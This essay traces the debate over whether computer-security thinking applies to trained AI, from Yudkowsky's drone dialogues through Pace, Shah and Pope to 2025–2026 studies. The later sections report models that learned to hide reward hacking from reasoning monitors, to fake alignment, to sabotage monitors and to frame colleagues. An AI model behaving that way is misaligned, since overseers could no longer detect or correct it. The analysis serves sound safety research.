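In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build merchant drones, which would fly around countries with poor market infrastructure, buying and selling things and using machine learning to set prices. Amber worries that somebody will fool the drones into giving out money. Mr. Topaz, who heads the project, says that of course the company won't program them to give money to just anyone. The company plans to start thinking about security after it has a prototype and a small pilot market.

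Coral thinks the project is hopeless. Topaz has described what the drones will do if everything goes as he intends, so she thinks he lacks even ordinary paranoia. She also doesn't think he can add security later. Amber imagines that developers could fix an insecure operating system by spending a couple of days adding password prompts. Coral replies that they have to make every part exposed to an attacker robust, along with every part those interact with, and so on through the system.

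That takes time and limits what the system can do. Coral says OpenBSD has less than a tenth of the capabilities of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, because its developers couldn't review that much code. She expects security to lengthen the drones' development by at least two years or 50 percent, whichever is less. Better tools wouldn't remove this disadvantage, since a careless competitor could use the same tools and skip the checks. Topaz's tests wouldn't reveal the danger, because ordinary testing mostly finds bugs that users run into by chance.

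A critic commenting on the second dialogue thought Coral was wrong that every connected part has to be robust. Qubes OS, an operating system built for security, runs programs in separate virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A small program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. An attacker who takes over the web browser can't reach documents in another virtual machine without also finding a flaw in the separation. The developers can therefore concentrate on the small core that everything else depends on.

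Another commenter pointed out that information can leak between virtual machines through timing, as it did from the password machine. The separation also doesn't protect valuable data inside the program the attacker has broken into. Qubes is also poor evidence that security can be left until later, because its developers made security a main goal from the beginning and accepted limits on graphics and ease of use. Apple's iOS, suggested in the same discussion, was a better counterexample. It became more secure than the commenter who suggested it had ever expected, even though that commenter thought Apple tended to put the user interface ahead of security.

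Coral herself mentions that the company could protect itself more cheaply by limiting the cash the drones carry, keeping enough money to reimburse every customer for a day's losses, and checking paper receipts daily. Amber says the company does none of this. These measures would have let it survive some attacks without having to secure every part of the drones.

A commenter who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy said that many businesses take this approach. Their yearly fraud losses are a tiny fraction of their costs. A hundredfold increase would put them out of business, but they consider that unlikely and decline to pay for everything their security experts want. Someone replied that small holes might unexpectedly grow, and that other companies' lack of concern isn't reassuring when they have no direct incentive to worry.

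The businesses' approach is sensible if they can measure their losses and tighten their controls before the losses ruin them. Coral makes an exception for low-stakes software, as Yudkowsky's Arbital page does for word processors. Whether her stricter demands apply to AI depends partly on whether its early failures would be small enough to learn from.

### The logistic success curve

Amber asks Coral to help anyway, because raising the chance of secure drones from 0 to 10 percent would be very valuable. Coral replies that hard work doesn't add percentage points to a project's chances. It multiplies the odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. She puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1 and thinks that some tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1. The same improvement has very different effects on other projects:

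| Chance of success before | Chance after a fivefold improvement in the odds |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% |
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 95% | 99% |

The 15 percent project has odds of 15/85, or 0.176. Multiplying those odds by five gives 0.88, which is a probability of 0.88/1.88, or 47 percent. A graph of probability against the logarithm of the odds is an S-shaped logistic curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Coral would have to multiply Topaz's odds by about 111,000 to raise his chance from one in a million to Amber's 10 percent, and that would take more than seven fivefold improvements. She would rather give up on him and look for a project that starts with a reasonable chance.

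The arithmetic is right, but one in a million is only Coral's guess about a man she hasn't met. The critic who had brought up Qubes asked whether she could make a million such predictions and get only one wrong. He gave PayPal as a counterexample. Its founders hadn't expected to face fraud, but it succeeded largely because it was good at fighting fraud.

Allowing for a small chance that Coral is wrong changes the answer. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that she has misjudged Topaz and that his project has a 15 percent chance of success. Its overall chance is about 0.15 percent, or 1,500 times her estimate, and a fivefold improvement in the odds would add about 0.3 percentage points. That could be worth a few conversations if the stakes are high, though it is still far from Amber's 10 percent.

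### Is the talent rare?

Yudkowsky recommends habits for researchers on the Arbital page, but in the dialogues he doubts that many people can acquire the most important one. Coral says that deep security is rare even among brilliant programmers, and that leaders who lack it can't recognize it in others. She thinks the drone company needs someone with the skill who is at least a cofounder, because Topaz would resist every expensive measure and an advisor appointed by investors would soon run out of influence. She says most investors couldn't find such a person and would be fooled by someone who boasts of rejecting over nine thousand common passwords.

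Her evidence is that many successful websites require passwords to mix letters, numbers and punctuation, so they accept "Password1!" but reject a long string of random words. She infers that nobody with both the knowledge and the status to object was anywhere near the people in charge.

John Maxwell, who had recently taken a computer security class, gave more mundane explanations for the password rules. The rules are easier to program than a measure of entropy, and programmers usually want to finish a feature rather than find the best solution. He also noted that the exam scores in his class had a single peak, rather than the two you might expect if people either have the talent or don't. This is weak evidence, because an exam may mostly test memorization.

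Maxwell's experience at work is more convincing. Attackers had exploited a company's website because an engineer used the standard print function instead of a special version that made text safe to display. Searching the code for the standard function would have prevented this and required no rare talent, but nobody had done it, even though the company had a security team. Maxwell blamed incentives, since nobody gets promoted for silently preventing an attack.

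The critic who brought up Qubes repeated the complaint about innate talent. He was probably Maxwell again, since he referred to these earlier points as his own. A commenter who had discussed the second dialogue with Yudkowsky beforehand agreed that it gave little evidence for the claim. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had wanted to bring the hypothesis to readers' attention, not defend it in detail.

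Other readers wondered whether a company could buy the skill it lacks. One suggested paying outsiders to break a test version of the drones. Another replied that companies often refuse to pay for reports of bugs that don't seem important to the person in charge, which is the problem Coral describes.

A third had seen a large medical equipment company succeed by putting one of its own developers in charge of security and sending him to training courses and hacker conferences. After some years he could judge consultants' work and hire real experts, so the company did acquire a skill it couldn't recognize at first. A second large company tried the same thing, but its security staff got fed up with their lack of influence and quit.

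## Does the analogy fit trained AI models? The dispute from 2019 to 2026

The first critic of the Arbital page doubted that training would produce an agent hostile to its makers. The dialogues didn't settle the question, and later writers argued about it with neural networks in mind. Hay could read AIXI's objective from its definition, but nobody can do that with a trained network, so these writers disagreed even about what kind of thing the designers had to guard against.

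### Pace's prison

In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019), Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, argued that making an AI useful and making it secure are different jobs. His post grew out of a discussion in which Ray Arnold worried that researchers might learn enough to build AGI before they learned enough to build it safely. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had replied that people get what they want from the things they build by understanding the parts and combining them deliberately, so better understanding of AI should make good outcomes more likely.

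Pace thought this left out what happens when something much more powerful than the designers works against them. In most fields the danger comes from outside, but AI researchers are trying to create powerful optimizers, so they may build the adversary themselves. He relied on Christiano's argument that an AI seeking influence would perform well in training. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such an AI.

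The computer scientist Stuart Russell often says that making a bridge stay up is part of building it. Pace replied that a slightly faulty AI is like a bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them from the engineers and waits until it can fall all at once.

His main example is a prison where the inmates do odd jobs. The guards start watching office block 17, rewarding good work there and punishing plotting. The work improves, but inmates who had meant to dig a tunnel in block 17 dig it in block 18 instead. If there are ten blocks and the guards go from watching five to watching nine, they would find 90 percent of tunnels instead of 50 percent, provided the inmates chose blocks at random. But inmates who know which blocks are unwatched will dig there, so the guards find no tunnels in either case.

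Pace used this to question whether every advance in understanding neural networks makes them safer. Researchers can already see every number inside a network, but they can't follow most of what it computes. If they learn to recognize one kind of bad reasoning and train against it, the network may learn to do the same reasoning in a way they can't yet recognize.

The example makes two big assumptions, that the inmates already want to escape and that they know where the guards are looking. It also considers only guards who watch nine of the ten blocks. Guards who could watch all ten would have a secure prison, and partial progress toward that might be worthwhile even if it catches nobody yet.

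Pace also criticized AI researcher Yann LeCun's remark that anyone competent would include a way to add terms to an AI's objective to prevent unforeseen bad behavior. Pace accepted that people can often fix an accidental fault after seeing it. But by the time a government notices that its computers are insecure, an intruder may already be inside and acting against it. LeCun's plan depends on the AI letting its designers make the change.

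### Shah and Bensinger

In the comments, Shah agreed that designers would need security against a powerful adversary, but he thought they should avoid building one. Ideally they would make an AI that tries to do what people want. If they couldn't, they could limit its power or not build it. Planning for a hostile and far more powerful AI, and then trying to secure it, seemed to him a last resort.

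Shah still wanted some of the caution that security people have. Suppose developers use a detector to stop hostile systems from arising during training. Nothing is attacking the detector yet, so its mistakes are accidents. But if it misses a hostile system, that system may then act against the developers, who will find it hard to correct. Shah concluded that developers need very low failure rates, even though no opponent is causing the failures. He added that his whole comment assumed fairly continuous progress in AI, and that he would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump.

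Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, pointed out that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid an adversary too. He quoted the Arbital page's rule that nobody should have to outwit the AI, along with the Omni Test. The difference was that Yudkowsky didn't think avoiding an adversary would be easy, and he wouldn't have wanted a safety plan to depend on it being easy even if he had suspected it was. Bensinger explained that Yudkowsky saw the security mindset mainly as a way to prevent an adversary from arising, and only secondarily as a precaution in case one does.

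Bensinger also quoted Nate Soares of MIRI, who compared AI to a program with a dozen flaws, each harmless in ordinary use. An attacker might combine all twelve, as with Felten's harmless failures. An AI's search can reach equally strange combinations because the maximum of an objective is often at an extreme. Bensinger quoted Scott Garrabrant as well, who agreed with Coral that the search matters more than any hostility behind it.

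Shah found this helpful and agreed that a plan without the assumption would be better, all else being equal. But he expected such a plan to take much more time and effort, and whether researchers had that time was an empirical question. He thought the world might agree not to build AGI if everyone believed it would probably kill them, but he didn't expect such an agreement if all the evidence suggested that a design would work unless it somehow ended up with more optimization than planned.

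He also expected AI systems to be less like AIXI than MIRI feared. He thought a system that ruthlessly pursued one simple goal would keep breaking common-sense rules and be useless long before it reached human-level intelligence. Successful systems would have to learn those rules, people's caution, and the obvious fact that people don't want to die. He hoped the remaining surprises would first cause failures small enough to learn from.

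Language models learned a great deal of common sense, as Shah expected. Even so, since late 2024 researchers have described many cases of capable reasoning models exploiting flaws in the tasks they were given. People noticed and survived these failures, which fits his hope, but a model can evidently understand what its users mean and still do something else to get a better score.

### Does training think back?

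Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5 percent, attacked the security analogy more directly in 2023. He was responding to an interview on the podcast Bankless in which Yudkowsky said AI was almost certain to end humanity. In the interview, Yudkowsky still compared AI with cryptography. He repeated his view that experts prove themselves by breaking existing systems, and suggested that some of the people who break them might turn to breaking AI.

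Pope replied that training has no clever opponent. If a security measure blocks 99 percent of new attacks, attackers will study it, and soon it will block almost none. But gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat an alignment technique after it is used, so Pope considered a technique that produces an AI with good values 99 percent of the time very close to a full solution.

The acceptable failure rate depends on how often developers use the training method and how much damage a failure would do. If they train 100 systems, each with an independent 1 percent chance of failure, the chance that all 100 come out well is only 37 percent (0.99^100). That could be acceptable if developers can find the bad systems and switch them off. If a single bad system could do irreparable damage, they need the very low failure rates that Shah asked for, even though training involves no adversary.

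Pope accepted that chatbots do face adversaries, because some users try to trick them into breaking their rules and often succeed. But he observed that ChatGPT didn't steer ordinary conversations toward inputs that would make it misbehave. People also have breaking points, such as extreme pain or exhaustion, and they try to avoid them. He thought it would be far easier to create an AI that avoids its breaking points than one that has none.

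Pope also doubted that a trained system would want to maximize its training objective. Language models learn by predicting text, so the analogy with Schmidhuber's compressing AI suggests they would prefer a world full of easily predicted text. Pope said that when a prompt told these models they could influence their future training data, their choices varied with the role the prompt gave them, and they didn't simply choose the text that was easiest to predict. This is evidence against assuming that training produces something like AIXI, though a model's answer to a prompt may not show what a much more capable agent would do with real control over its data.

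Pope's objection to Yudkowsky's remark about experts also applies to the motto "show me what you've broken." He said that people can usually tell whether someone has broken a system in computer security, but often can't in alignment. For example, in 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that would learn to recognize human happiness in faces, voices and body language, then making that happiness the innate goal of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Pope doubted that Hibbard's plan would work, but didn't accept that Yudkowsky had broken it. Yudkowsky's objection assumes that a powerful trained AI will maximize its reward signal as AIXI does, which was the point in dispute.

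Pope also rejected Yudkowsky's argument from evolution, replying that evolution mostly shaped how people learn and that much of what they value comes from experience. Evolution couldn't select against a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas AI developers can train directly against behavior they see and dislike. This weakens the analogy considerably, though not for behavior that developers can't see.

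The best reply came from a commenter who agreed that training isn't an attempt to trick anybody. The commenter described it as a search for a program that performs well on the training data, by the measure of error the developers chose. Those choices largely determine whether the resulting AI is hostile. The commenter thought most choices would miss the narrow target of an aligned AI, so developers need the security mindset before training starts, when they decide what to optimize.

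Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be "thinking back" at its makers, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. But he thought researchers had made enormous progress on stopping AIs from gaming their instructions. His example was a study of the language model RoBERTa, which went from learning new tasks through superficial shortcuts to preferring real grammatical patterns as its pretraining increased.

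The commenter's reply avoids the mistake of treating gradient descent as an enemy, but it works only if the target is narrow, which the commenter didn't show. Pope's separation between training and its result isn't entirely sound either. Training takes many steps, so a hostile agent that emerged halfway through could affect the rest of the run. Both men's positions therefore depend on what training produces, and by 2026 researchers had some direct evidence about that.

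### A penalty on visible reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this reasoning to look for reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, highlighted a result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run outside any production model, a penalty for hacking had accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

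Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. The share of cases in which the model said nothing about the hack rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, the words stayed about as frequent, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop.

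If the features of the solutions are a good guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would have been 126 at the end, with silent hacks rising from about 11 to 46. A developer who only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half while it was getting worse.

This seems to be a case of the nearest unblocked strategy. The penalty lowered the score for mentioning a hack, and hacking without mentioning it was the most similar behavior that still scored well. The case also resembles Pace's prison, but it doesn't require an inmate who wants to escape, because gradient descent makes lower-scoring reasoning less common. Pope was right that training need not involve an opponent who reasons against the developers, but the developers would still have lost much of their ability to see the problem.

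The same result also partly supports the critics. Google found the effect by measuring it, in a run that harmed nobody, and could avoid it by not penalizing the reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) used the result to explain why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. They also reported that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although it occasionally tried to game its grading during training. Shah had hoped for early failures of about this size.

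Cheng's less comforting example was Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model that turned out to be better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures the ability didn't exist yet. Anyone relying on the model's written reasoning to reveal bad behavior was assuming something they had no way to check. A written safety-story might at least have made that assumption explicit.

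### From reward hacking to hostility

Google's result concerns a model that cheats on its tasks, but it doesn't show that cheating turns a model against people, which is the step the first critic found speculative. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested that step in 2025. They gave a model documents written for the experiment and then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic used for its products, where it learned to cheat. In tests that had little to do with coding, the model then pretended to share its trainers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged work.

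A 2026 reproduction by Sid Black and colleagues, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, had more mixed results. They trained openly available models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on programming-contest problems. The models consistently learned to reward hack. Some also behaved very badly in other tests, such as by disrupting a monitor or framing a colleague, but this varied a lot between models, runs and tests.

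These experiments connect the two problems the critic had separated. Developers reward a flawed target, the model learns to exploit it, and it sometimes becomes an agent with broader bad aims. The link to the Arbital page is an inference, but if it holds, a strange flaw in a training task deserves attention even when the flaw itself does no harm. However, the second group did not find that hacking reliably led to hostility. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found three measures that worked: preventing the hacking, giving the model more varied safety training, and telling it during training that the hack was allowed. The third is odd because it leaves the hacking in place and seems to change what the model learns from it.

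Developers often add a penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behavior. Black and colleagues also found that models trained with this penalty still learned to hack, but their written reasoning described them as honestly solving the problem. This happened even though the training wasn't designed to penalize admissions of hacking, so Google's rule of leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough to keep it honest. The relation to hostility wasn't simple, however, because the models showed more of the broader misbehavior without the penalty.

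### Safe because it is weak

A company that wants to release a model has to argue from the evidence it has. In a pilot report on the risk from its models, Anthropic (2025) claimed separately that the models had weak deception abilities on complex tasks and that they lacked consistent dangerous goals. Separating these claims is close to what Coral wanted from a safety-story.

Anthropic didn't present the report as an answer to the Omni Test, but under that test only the claim about goals would matter, not the claim about weakness, because an omnipotent AI could easily deceive anyone. Yet Anthropic's evidence about goals came partly from audits and tests, which a model that was good at deception might pass while hiding its goals. Anthropic itself asked whether deception could be distorting its picture of the model's goals. The claim about weakness therefore makes the claim about goals more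 believable, and without it, a developer would know less about whether the model could pass the Omni Test.

That support is temporary, because a more capable model may be better at deception, which would make the same audit results weaker evidence. Anthropic also admitted that it was not highly confident that its tests had drawn out the models' full abilities. Yudkowsky's objection to relying on an AI's limits seems right for a design meant to last through large gains in capability. It is less useful to someone deciding about a particular model this month, who can't make it omnipotent and has to use the available evidence.

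Some researchers now also plan for models that nobody can trust, an approach called "AI control" that Google lists among its safety measures. But by the Arbital page's standard, this can only be a second line of defense.
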